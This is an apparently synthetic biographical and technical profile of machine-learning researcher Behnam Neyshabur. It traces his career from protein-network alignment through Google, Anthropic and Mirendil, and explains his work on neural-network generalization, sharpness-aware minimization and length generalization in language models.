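# Behnam Neyshabur: from generalization theory to Google, Anthropic and Mirendil

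## Who Behnam Neyshabur is and where he has worked

Behnam Neyshabur is a machine-learning researcher and the chief executive of Mirendil, a San Francisco company that builds AI to do the work of AI researchers, from designing experiments to running the next round of training. He became known for research on why large neural networks perform well on data they were not trained on. He later worked on reasoning in language models at Google and then at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

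Outside the field, his best-known contribution is probably SAM (sharpness-aware minimization), a training method that looks for settings of a network that can change slightly without much loss of performance. SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) introduces him as its co-inventor. Hamid (2026), in *Mirendil*, does the same and also credits him with "foundational work on why deep learning generalizes", but Hamid was writing for Kleiner Perkins, an investor in the company, and had reason to be generous. On his homepage, Neyshabur reports more than 30,000 citations and an h-index of at least 50, meaning that at least 50 of his papers have 50 or more citations each. The citation total somewhat overstates his individual contribution because it includes the reports on Google's Gemini models, which he shares with the whole Gemini team. But the SAM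 paper has only four authors, and he is the first author of much of the theory.

Most of the dates below are Neyshabur's own, taken from his homepage (an undated copy is online), his Google Research profile and his doctoral thesis. These sources cover his career up to his arrival at Anthropic in late 2024. The month he left Anthropic and the founding date of Mirendil come from press reports and a company directory.

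### Protein networks and a doctorate in Chicago

The oldest journal article on his list, published with three co-authors in *Bioinformatics* in 2013, presents NETAL, a method for aligning protein networks, which are unrelated to neural networks. In a diagram of a protein network, each dot is a protein in an organism, and a line joins any two proteins that interact. Aligning the networks of yeast and humans, for example, means pairing yeast proteins with human ones so that as many lines as possible match. If A and B interact in yeast, and X and Y interact in humans, then pairing A with X and B with Y matches one line. A good alignment lets biologists guess what an unstudied protein does from what its counterpart does.

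He took his PhD at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a small graduate institute for computer science. His interim adviser there was Jinbo Xu, who works on computational biology. In the acknowledgments to his thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur thanks Xu for encouraging him to continue in whatever area suited his interests best. He chose machine learning and studied under Nathan Srebro, whose classes had drawn him to the subject. He and Xu were still publishing together on proteins in 2018, when they used deep learning to predict from protein sequences which proteins interact.

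His early papers with Srebro were about hashing, a way of turning an item such as a photograph into a short string of bits so that similar items get similar strings. He turned to neural networks around 2014. Neyshabur partly credits an internship at Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley, where he and Rina Panigrahy spent what he guesses were several hundred hours trying to understand neural networks theoretically. About three years before finishing his thesis, he told Srebro that he wanted to understand what makes deep learning models perform well in practice. He remembers Srebro helping him find the right questions and state them formally. During another internship, at Microsoft Research in New York, he turned for a time to bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs they can discover only by trying them.

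The thesis is dated August 2017, and Srebro and the other three committee members (Yury Makarychev, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Gregory Shakhnarovich) signed it on 1 September. Neyshabur gives the summer of 2017 on his Google Research profile, which is consistent with these dates.

### The problem he chose

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means changing the weights a little at a time until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples.

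Suppose a researcher trains a network to tell cats from dogs, using 1,000 labelled photographs. The *training error* is the share of those photographs that the trained network gets wrong. If it gets none wrong, the training error is zero. The researcher then tries the network on 200 photographs it wasn't trained on, and it mislabels 10 of them, so the *test error* is 5%.

The researcher wants to know the chance of a mistake on a photograph drawn at random from all the photographs the network might be given. Nobody can compute that, because nobody has all the photographs, so the researcher uses the test error as an estimate. The training error is a much worse estimate, because training has fitted the weights to those 1,000 photographs.

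*Generalization* is how well a trained model does on data outside its training set. A model can have low training error and still generalize badly. For example, a program that stores all 1,000 training photographs with their labels, and answers "dog" for any other photograph, has zero training error. But if half of the new photographs show cats, its test error is 50%, no better than tossing a coin, because it has only memorized the examples.

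Modern networks can behave like that program because they are usually *over-parameterized*, meaning they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit their training data. For example, if the training data consists of two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), a straight line can fit them with two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, and only the line y = x passes through both. A curve of the form y = a + bx + cx² has three adjustable numbers, one more than it needs, and infinitely many such curves pass through both points. One of them is the line y = x. Another is y = 100x² − 99x, which also has zero training error but drops to −24.5 halfway between the points. If a new data point is at (0.5, 0.5), the line predicts it exactly and the curve misses by 25.

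The two original points give no reason to prefer the line to the curve. A large network presents the same problem, but with millions or billions of spare numbers where the curve has one. Neyshabur writes in his thesis that many settings of the weights reach the lowest possible training error, and that many of those generalize badly. Which one a researcher gets depends on where the weights start, the rule for updating them, how large each step is and when training stops. The "implicit regularization" in the thesis's title is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others, even though nobody wrote that preference into the objective.

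### Princeton, New York and Google

After his doctorate, Neyshabur held two postdoctoral posts, one at New York University and one at the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, where he belonged to the programme in theoretical machine learning. The institute's directory entry, *Behnam Neyshabur* (2017), lists his years there as 2017–2018. Neyshabur does not date the New York post, but it must fall between the summer of 2017 and his move to Google in 2019.

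He names Sanjeev Arora and Yann LeCun as his mentors in this period. In 2018 he published a paper with Arora and two others on proving better generalization guarantees by compressing networks. His paper with LeCun, Srebro and two others on over-parameterization appeared at a conference in 2019. His postdoctoral work thus continued the subject of his thesis.

Neyshabur joined Google in 2019 and left as a senior staff research scientist. He was also a team lead for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and co-led the Blueshift group, which built the mathematics model Minerva. He met Harsh Mehta, now his co-founder, at Google. According to *估值68亿！前Anthropic员工拿下融资，英伟达投了* (2026), a report on their company by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, Mehta wrote to Neyshabur unprompted when Neyshabur had just arrived, and recalls that he was already somewhat known in AI. By 2021 the two had published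 a paper together on how the scale of a neural network's initial weights can cause it to memorize its training data.

Neyshabur's main research subject changed while he was at Google. On his Google profile, he says that he is mainly interested in the reasoning and algorithmic abilities of large language models, and that he is still interested in generalization.

A *language model* is a neural network that predicts text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), and a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write an answer, the model produces one fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again.

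*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of making such a model, in which it learns to predict text or code. For example, a file might contain the comment "add the two numbers" above the line "return a + b". The model is given the file up to "return a +" and has to predict what follows. If it gives "b" too low a probability, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make "b" more likely next time. Training repeats this process on an enormous number of other passages. No one has to label anything, because the text itself contains the right answers. Later stages adapt the model to particular uses. Minerva, for instance, began as a model pretrained on general text, which the team then trained further on technical material.

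The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* reports that Neyshabur spent more than five years at Google DeepMind. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) describes him as a senior staff research scientist there, and Rojas (2026), in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, places Blueshift there too. Neyshabur himself writes only "Google" on both his pages, one of which is a profile on the Google Research site.

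A 2023 reorganization at Google explains most of the disagreement. In April of that year, Google merged the Brain team, then part of Google Research, with its London-based laboratory DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Neyshabur had a Google Research profile and later helped lead work on Gemini, a Google DeepMind project. He therefore most likely joined Google Research in 2019 and became part of Google DeepMind through the merger, without changing employer. If so, he spent perhaps a year and a half at Google DeepMind, and The Decoder's figure of five years covers his whole time at Google.

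The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026) also compresses his career, saying he spent more than five years at Alphabet, Google's parent company, "co-leading reasoning research for Gemini". He was there that long, but the first Gemini report on his publication list dates from December 2023, so Gemini can account for only the last part of that time.

### Anthropic and Mirendil

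Neyshabur moved to Anthropic in late 2024, according to his homepage and press reports. He was a principal research scientist and co-led the Discovery team, which aimed to build what he calls an AI Scientist/Engineer, a system that can carry out long research and engineering tasks. He says he has pursued that goal since 2021. In *Investing in Mirendil*, the investors Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) credit him with more than seven years of work on AI for science at Google and Anthropic. That figure seems rounded up, since 2019 to the end of 2025 is at most seven years and his first papers at Google were still about how networks generalize.

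Such a system has to be an *agent*, which is a language model that acts over many steps, using what it finds at each step to decide what to do next. If a user asks why a program is slow, an ordinary chatbot lists likely causes, while an agent can run the program, time each part, rewrite the slowest one and run the program again to see whether the change helped. Research requires the same process over a much longer period, and Mirendil (2026) describes its platform as hundreds of agents that write code and run experiments for days at a time.

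He left Anthropic in December 2025, after about a year. His homepage gives no date for this. It says only that he worked there "until recently" and is "starting something new." The Next Web places his departure soon after the release of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. 智东西 and The Decoder both give December, with The Decoder citing the news site The Information. These reports are not fully independent, because they draw on a few original articles and on the company. But no source gives a different month, and the founders would have had little reason to misstate it.

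The founding date of Mirendil is less certain. Fundup AI's directory entry, *Mirendil*, gives late 2025, while an article by 智东西, compiled from Mirendil's announcement and *The Wall Street Journal*, gives March 2026. In an undated report for The Information on talks about a first funding round, Hornstein, Gardizy and Muppidi describe Mirendil only as a new company.

March 2026 is the better-supported date. The directory entry still has a button inviting the company to claim it, so Mirendil has probably never checked the details, and "late 2025" may only be when Neyshabur and Mehta quit their jobs. Both dates could also be right if the founders began work in December and registered the company in March. Without a registration document, "early 2026" is the safest short answer. Mirendil launched publicly on 24 June 2026, with Neyshabur as chief executive, Mehta as chief technology officer, two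 other co-founders (Shayan Salehian and Tara Rezaei), and a staff of about 20 researchers and engineers.

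## Why large neural networks generalize: his work from 2014 to 2021

In classical learning theory, the way to keep a model from fitting its training data but failing on new data is to use fewer weights. A model with more weights can represent more functions, so a good fit to the training data is weaker evidence that it will do well on new data. According to this theory, as a network grows, its test error should fall at first, because the network can represent the real pattern better, and then rise as it begins to fit accidents of the training set. Large networks often don't behave this way. Most of Neyshabur's work between 2014 and 2021 was about why they don't and what to measure instead of the number of weights.

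### The 2014 experiment

For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro trained networks of increasing size on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They shrank every image to 100 pixels. Each network had one hidden layer, a row of units between the pixels and the ten outputs. Each hidden unit was a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

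On MNIST, with 50,000 training images, a network with 32 hidden units, and so 32 × (100 + 10) = 3,520 weights, was enough to reach zero training error. More units can't improve the fit to the training data, so on the classical account they should only raise test error. But test error kept falling as the network grew, and it did not go back up even with 455 or more units, when the weights outnumber the training images.

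To rule out the possibility that larger networks were just better at representing the data, the three researchers trained a tiny network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and replaced every label with its predictions. A network of that size could then represent the relabelled data perfectly, so a bigger one had no advantage in representing it. As network size increased, test error still kept falling after training error had reached zero. The same thing happened when they also randomized 5% of the labels.

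The training objective included no penalty on complexity, so Neyshabur and his coauthors concluded that implicit regularization was probably leading to simple solutions. Randomness in the training didn't seem to be the cause, since a method that uses the whole training set at every step gave almost identical results.

The experiment is good evidence that the number of weights is not what keeps these networks from overfitting, but it doesn't identify what does, as the paper acknowledges. Neyshabur and his coauthors guessed that the overall size of the weights matters more than their number.

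### The path norm and Path-SGD

The sum of the squared weights is the obvious measure of their size, but it can't be a good guide to how a ReLU network will do on new data, because it can change greatly while the network's function stays the same. For example, a hidden unit with one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 3 contributes 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 to the output when the input is 1. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives 20 and 0.3, which leaves the contribution the same for this and every other input. But the sum of squares rises about thirtyfold, from 4 + 9 = 13 to 400 + 0.09 = 400.09.

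The product of the two weights stays at 6, which suggests measuring products instead. To compute the *path norm* of a whole network, one multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output, squares these products, adds them up and takes the square root. If the network above had a second hidden unit with weights 1 and 4, its path norm would be √(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.2, and rescaling the units would not change it. A network with two hidden layers of 4,000 units each has about 125 billion such paths on full-size MNIST images, but a single pass through the layers can compute the sum.

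*Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) applied the same idea to training. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes how fast the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) changes with each weight, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. SGD updates the two versions of the example network very differently. Suppose the input is 1, the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output, and the step size is 0.1. The loss then changes with the incoming weight at a rate equal to the outgoing weight, and with the outgoing weight at a rate equal to the incoming weight.

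Path-SGD divides each weight's step by a correction factor. It computes this factor by multiplying together the other weights on each path through that weight, squaring each product, and adding up the squares. This example has only one path, so the factor for the incoming weight is 3² = 9 in the original version and 0.3² = 0.09 in the rescaled one.

| Starting weights | After one SGD step | New output | After one Path-SGD step | New output |
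|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1.7 and 2.8 | 4.76 | 1.967 and 2.95 | 5.80 |
| 20 and 0.3 | 19.97 and −1.7 | −33.95 | 19.667 and 0.295 | 5.80 |

Two networks that initially compute the same function compute different functions after SGD, but still compute the same function after Path-SGD. The paper proves that the Path-SGD result holds in general.

In tests on four image datasets, starting from badly balanced weights severely impaired SGD and AdaGrad, another training method, but didn't affect Path-SGD. From balanced weights, Path-SGD often learned faster and sometimes ended with considerably lower test error, though SGD did slightly better on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories). So accounting for the symmetry helped, but these results don't establish that the path norm is the hidden complexity sought in the 2014 paper.

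### A guarantee built from norms and margins

A *generalization bound* is a proven ceiling on the error a network will make on new data, computed from the network and its training set. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved one that doesn't depend mainly on counting weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it has this form:

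true error ≤ training error at margin γ + √( B² · d² · h · P² · S / (γ² · m) )

- **γ** is the margin. A network gives each category a score, and its margin on an example is the score of the right category minus the highest of the others. The training error at margin γ counts an example as wrong unless the network gets it right by more than γ.
- **m** is the number of training examples. More examples lower the ceiling.
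- **B** is the greatest length an input can have, **d** the number of layers, and **h** the number of units per layer.
- **P** is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the most by which it can stretch an input. Ten layers with norm 2 give P = 1,024, while ten layers with norm 1 give P = 1.
- **S** has one term per layer, its sum of squared weights divided by its squared spectral norm. The term is near 1 if the layer stretches inputs mainly in one direction, and reaches h if it stretches all directions equally.

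*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes P as the network's sensitivity to its inputs and the margin as its confidence. The bound is low for a network that is confident but not sensitive. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 changes neither P nor S, so the bound avoids the flaw in the sum of squares.

The proof adds random noise to the weights. If a network can take a lot of noise before its outputs move by a quarter of the margin, its weights don't need to be very precise, and a theorem from the PAC-Bayes framework turns that tolerance into a generalization guarantee. The main step is showing that P limits how far the outputs can move. Because the proof relies on tolerance to noise, the result is an early link between generalization and sharpness, the subject of his later work on SAM.

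Neyshabur and his co-authors acknowledge that, even in the most favourable case, their bound improves on one from counting weights only if each layer's term in S is well below h/d. Bartlett and colleagues had published a similar bound shortly before, using a different proof, and Neyshabur and his co-authors say that Bartlett's revised version is strictly better than theirs.

### The uniform-convergence objection

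A bound can be far too high and still be informative if it rises and falls with the actual error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether these bounds do. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with different numbers of training examples, m, and computed both Bartlett's bound and a version of Neyshabur's that uses the distance of the weights from their starting values. Test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times more data, the networks made about 63% fewer errors while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8, mainly because P grew roughly in proportion to m. They updated the weights after every example, and report that the bounds behave better with larger batches.

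Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that the problem was the method of proof. These bounds rely on *uniform convergence*, which means showing that, for nearly every possible training set, every network in some class has a training error close to its true error. They constructed a case where this fails. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal its category and a huge number that are pure noise. Training gives the classifier the right weights on the informative coordinates, but its weights on the other coordinates reflect noise in the training examples. Those weights hardly affect its predictions on new inputs, so test error is tiny.

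Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set gives another set that is just as likely to occur, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong, because the residue now works against the right answer. A proof that covers all likely training sets at once has to account for this pairing, so it can't guarantee an error much below 100%. Restricting the class to classifiers that training produces and that have tiny test error doesn't help. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network trained in the ordinary way to tell two nested spheres apart.

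Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexample but reject the conclusion that uniform convergence is useless. They replace the trained predictor with a surrogate, for example the one the same training would have produced from noiseless labels. Uniform convergence can explain why the surrogate generalizes, and other arguments account for the difference between the surrogate and the real predictor. They apply this approach to linear regression and to an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's.

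The reply in effect defends the method of proof but not Neyshabur's bound, and it doesn't change the finding that the bound rises as the error falls. Someone still has to find a suitable surrogate for a realistic deep network.

### Ranking forty measures

By 2019 researchers had proposed dozens of complexity measures, usually with evidence from only a few networks. That year, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested about 40 of them on the same set of networks in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven training and design settings, such as depth, width, learning rate and batch size, using three values for each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. Repeat runs and a second dataset of house numbers brought the total above 10,000. They trained every network to the same loss, because otherwise the training loss alone would have predicted which networks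 did better.

They scored each measure in two main ways. For Kendall's τ, they took every pair of networks and checked whether the one with the higher complexity also had the larger gap between test and training error. A score of 1 means the measure orders every pair correctly, 0 means it does no better than guessing, and −1 means it orders every pair backwards. A measure can score well on τ by tracking a single setting, so they also computed Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in one setting and averages the results over all seven settings. A measure that tracked depth perfectly but was otherwise random would score 0.362 on τ but only 0.11 on Ψ.

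| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Size of weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The spectral-norm bound, from the same family as Neyshabur's own, did worst of these, ordering only about 23% of pairs correctly, which is worse than random guessing. The path norm did reasonably well. The best sharpness measure uses the largest change, relative to each weight's size, that a network can take before its training error passes 10%. On Ψ, it beat a comparison score that used the true gap with a little random noise added (0.487).

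These averages make the measures look more reliable than they are. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 of them and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction in at least one experimental setting. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that the path norm is fragile as well. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and changed only the optimizer or the learning rate. Test error barely changed, but the path norm changed by about six orders of magnitude, and its trend with more data took a different shape. The path norm removes one arbitrary influence on the size of the weights, but others evidently remain.

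### Sharpness-aware minimization

If sharpness predicts poor generalization, it makes sense to train networks to be less sharp. Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, a team that included Neyshabur, proposed to minimize

max L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, plus λ‖w‖²

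where L is the training loss, w the weights, ε a change to them, and ρ the largest change allowed. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. Suppose a network has a single weight and its loss has two minima, both at zero. Near one, the loss is 100 times the squared distance from the minimum, and near the other it is just the squared distance. With ρ = 0.1, the worst nearby loss is 1 at the sharp minimum and 0.01 at the flat one. Ordinary training has no reason to prefer either, but SAM's objective favours the flat one.

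Finding the worst nearby point exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it at each step:

1. Take a batch of training examples and compute the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary downhill step, using the second gradient.

Each SAM step needs two gradients instead of one, so it takes about twice as much computation. To keep the comparison fair, the team let the ordinary runs train for twice as long. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, SAM cut the error of the network ResNet-152 from 20.3% to 18.4%. On CIFAR-10, it cut another network's error from 2.2% to 1.6%. The gains were largest on mislabelled data. With 80% label noise on CIFAR-10, ordinary SGD reached 26.2% accuracy on clean test images and SAM reached 77.9%.

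The team also measured the maximum curvature of the loss at the end of training. It was about 24 without SAM and 1 with it, so by this measure SAM did find flatter solutions. But two of their results fit the theory less well. SAM worked better when each uphill move used only a small part of the batch, although the theorem behind it concerns the whole training set. Performance also got worse when they made the gradient calculation more exact.

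### Is flatness the reason SAM works?

Sharpness has the same flaw as the sum of squares, because rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function the network computes. In the example unit with weights 2 and 3, raising the outgoing weight by 0.1 moves the output from 6 to 6.2. In the rescaled version, with weights 20 and 0.3, the same change moves it from 6 to 8, so this version looks sharper.

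Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, therefore included measures of sharpness that this kind of rescaling doesn't change. They compared image networks trained with and without SAM, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Networks trained with these methods were often sharper than those trained without them, yet generalized better. These results don't contradict the curvature that Foret and colleagues reported, since that measurement depends on scale, but they make it hard to attribute SAM's success to any flatness that is a property of the function itself.

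There is also theoretical evidence against flatness as an explanation for generalization. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that even in convex problems, where the loss has a simple bowl-like shape, a close relative of SAM can reach a flat minimum that generalizes worse than the solution from ordinary gradient descent. SAM itself can end at a minimum that isn't flat. These cases are specially constructed, so although they rule out a general law that flatter minima generalize better, they don't show what happens in typical networks.

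The most direct test is Harwani's *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026). It uses *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later, quite suddenly, starts to do well on test data. Harwani trained small networks to add numbers modulo 97 or 113. Networks trained with SAM alone became much flatter but kept memorizing, while those trained with weight decay alone eventually generalized. With both, they generalized in as little as a quarter of the passes through the data that weight decay alone needed. SAM doubles the computation in each pass, so the saving in computation is closer to half.

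Harwani presents this as a challenge to a 2025 paper in which Han and colleagues called flatness necessary for grokking. Flat networks that still memorize show only that flatness isn't sufficient. The evidence that it isn't necessary is Harwani's separate finding that sharp solutions often generalize.

SAM improves accuracy, but flatness seems to be something that can help training rather than the property that makes a network generalize. In Harwani's experiments, whether a network generalized at all depended on the pressure towards small weights. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro guessed something similar in 2014, but they were trying to explain networks that generalized without anyone imposing that pressure, while Harwani imposed it deliberately.

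## Reasoning in language models: his work at Google

In the work on complexity measures and SAM, the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. At Google, Neyshabur turned increasingly to *out-of-distribution* data, meaning test data that differ systematically from the training data. A test photograph might have an unusual background, for example. Reasoning problems often differ in length, so a model that has learned from short problems has to solve longer ones.

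### Cows on grass, camels on sand

A network trained on photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand will do much worse on cows in deserts and camels in meadows. Networks rely on the background even when shape alone is enough to identify every animal and the background isn't needed. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur set out to explain why.

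One cause they found is that training slows down as the fit improves. Consider a classifier that takes two signals, shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and background (+1 for grass, −1 for sand). It multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and answers "cow" if the total is positive. If 90% of the training photographs show the animal on its usual background and both weights start at zero, the first training step raises the background weight 80% as much as the shape weight, because 90% of the photographs raise it and 10% lower it.

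If the loss falls exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident, the background weight then settles at about 1.1. The shape weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of the training time. It takes about 100,000 steps of size 1 to reach 11, ten times the background weight, and about 6 billion to reach 22. If training stops when the shape weight is 11, a camel on grass with a hard-to-see shape, giving a signal of −0.05 instead of −1, scores −0.55 + 1.1 = 0.55, so the classifier labels it a cow.

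Nagarajan and colleagues proved that this logarithmic pace holds for a whole class of deliberately easy tasks, and that a stronger correlation makes the background's influence fade more slowly. To test the idea on real networks, they made two versions of each image, one with a misleading feature that matched its category and one with a feature that didn't. They then duplicated the matching versions until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no new images, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set performed worse when the feature changed at test time.

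Their other explanation builds on the earlier finding that fitting more examples takes larger weights. If the background is enough to classify most photographs, the shape weights only have to fit the exceptions, so a classifier that uses the background can have smaller weights overall. In 2014 Neyshabur had suspected that small weights help networks generalize to data similar to their training data, but in this explanation, favoring small weights makes networks worse on data that differ from it.

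### The Blueshift team

The 2020 paper lists Neyshabur's affiliation as Blueshift, the Google team he co-led. The Aspen Center for Physics' *Meet Our Physicists* describes the team, under its present leader, the physicist Adam Brown, as aiming to improve the scientific and reasoning abilities of AI. That description also fits what Blueshift was publishing by 2022, which was mainly about language models.

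Length mattered to the team because, in collections of formal proofs and worked mathematics problems, most solutions are short and only a few are very long. A model that could extend what it learned from the short ones would need far fewer long examples.

### Training on short problems, testing on long ones

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studied two simple tasks. In the parity task, a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and must decide whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A person can do this for a string of any length by going from left to right and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1. In the other task, the model reads a short program that sets variables to true or false and must give the final value of one of them.

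The team began with *fine-tuning*, or training a pretrained model further on examples of a particular task. They used versions of Google's language model LaMDA with 244 million to 64 billion weights. Models trained on strings of up to about 20 digits did well on those lengths but failed on longer strings, up to 40 digits. Models trained on programs of 3 to 8 steps got worse rapidly as the programs grew towards 19 steps. The largest model had the same problem as the smallest.

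In a further experiment, the team fixed every string at 30 digits and trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones. Accuracy was 100% within that range and no better than guessing outside it. Anil and colleagues concluded that the model was counting all the ones at once and looking up the answer for that count, which doesn't work for a count it has never seen. On the programs, a model trained with the lines in random order, so that it could not follow them step by step, did about as well on long programs as one trained with the lines in the correct order.

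Accuracy on familiar lengths did not predict accuracy on longer ones. Networks with the same design, the same data and nearly the same loss on familiar lengths performed very differently on longer strings, depending on the learning rate and batch size. This is another example of implicit regularization, but the test data in Neyshabur's earlier work could not have revealed the difference.

The team then fine-tuned the models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which for parity means writing the running result after each digit. This did not solve the problem either. When the string was too long, the models made mistakes even in the early steps, which were no different from steps in the training data. When the team hid everything the current step didn't need, leaving only the next digit and the last running result, the models had perfect accuracy on longer strings. They could carry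 out each step, but the rest of the text interfered.

Putting worked examples in the *prompt*, the text a user gives the model, had a different effect. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model has to pick up the method from the examples. The team rephrased parity as a story in which people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and each worked step gave the coin's new state. After a few short examples, a LaMDA model with 128 billion weights often correctly tracked the coin through as many as 20 flips.

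| Method | Familiar lengths | Longer problems | Better with larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning on worked steps | Near-perfect | Poor | No |
| Worked steps in the prompt | Fair | Fair | Yes |
| Worked steps in the prompt, plus fine-tuning | Near-perfect | Near-perfect on coin flips, but not on programs | Yes |

With the combined method, the error rate per coin flip stayed roughly constant regardless of the problem's length. Longer problems are still harder because errors add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 4 steps without a mistake 96% of the time, but 20 steps only 82% of the time. This decline is gradual, whereas accuracy had collapsed on longer problems with fine-tuning alone.

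The results on programs are a reason not to read too much into the coin-flip results. Before fine-tuning, the model was already good at long coin-flip problems but much worse at long programs. Anil and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning helps a model handle longer problems only when it already has most of the skill.

### Writing an algorithm into the prompt

If worked examples in a prompt can teach a model a method, it should matter how fully they explain it. In 182 + 376, the last digits add up to 8, with no carry, and the next pair adds up to 15, which carries 1. A model given only these results might learn the correct rule, that a sum of 10 or more produces a carry, or a wrong one, that the second pair of digits always does.

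Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, tried to leave no room for the wrong conclusion. Their *algorithmic prompt* spells out every operation, including how to work out the carry. For 128 + 367, it lists the digits of both numbers and then goes through these steps:

| Digits left | Sum, including the carry | Digit to write | New carry | Answer so far |
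|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 8 and 3, 6, 7 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 5 | (15 − 5) / 10 = 1 | 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3, 6 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 9 | (9 − 9) / 10 = 0 | 95 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 | 4 | (4 − 4) / 10 = 0 | 495 |

Copying out the remaining digits at each step means that the model always takes the last digit in each list and never has to find, say, the seventh.

The team gave three such examples, with answers of at most five digits, to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Codex was right on 90.5% of sums with 19-digit answers, compared with 9.5% when the prompt contained only questions and answers. On 20-digit parity problems, its accuracy was 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose from 5.5% to 79.7% on multiplication and from 16.7% to 65.6% on subtraction.

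To check that Codex was following the instructions and not just recalling how to add, the team put mistakes in the prompt, such as 8 + 6 + 0 = 15 in place of 8 + 7 + 0 = 15. A few mistakes did little harm, but accuracy fell to almost zero when every step contained one. This is good evidence that the model was using the method in the prompt. It also drew on what it already knew, since replacing familiar terms such as "Max" with misleading ones such as "Min" lowered accuracy considerably. Codex added the individual digits correctly every time, and the remaining errors came mostly from copying and counting digits.

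The method worked less well when addition was one step in a larger problem. On a set of 50 math word problems with large numbers, the team had one copy of the model write the solution and send each addition to a second copy, which had the algorithmic prompt. The share of correct answers rose from 27.4% to 55.8%, because 98.4% of the additions were right, up from 61.9%. But the first copy set up the problem correctly only 57.7% of the time, down from 70.6%. Zhou and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the special markers for requesting an addition made the model worse at ordinary reasoning.

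A calculator would have done the additions perfectly, but the team didn't use one because many skills, such as simplifying an equation, have no calculator that can do all the work. A person still had to know the algorithm and write it out in full, so the experiments show a model carrying out a method on longer problems rather than discovering one.

### Minerva

Minerva took a broader approach by training a language model on a lot of mathematics. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, started from PaLM, a general language model from Google, in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. They continued its training on a collection with 38.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of technical text, 21 billion from scientific preprints and 17.5 billion from web pages containing mathematics. They kept the formulas when they stripped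 the formatting from the web pages, so equations such as E = mc² stayed intact in the training text.

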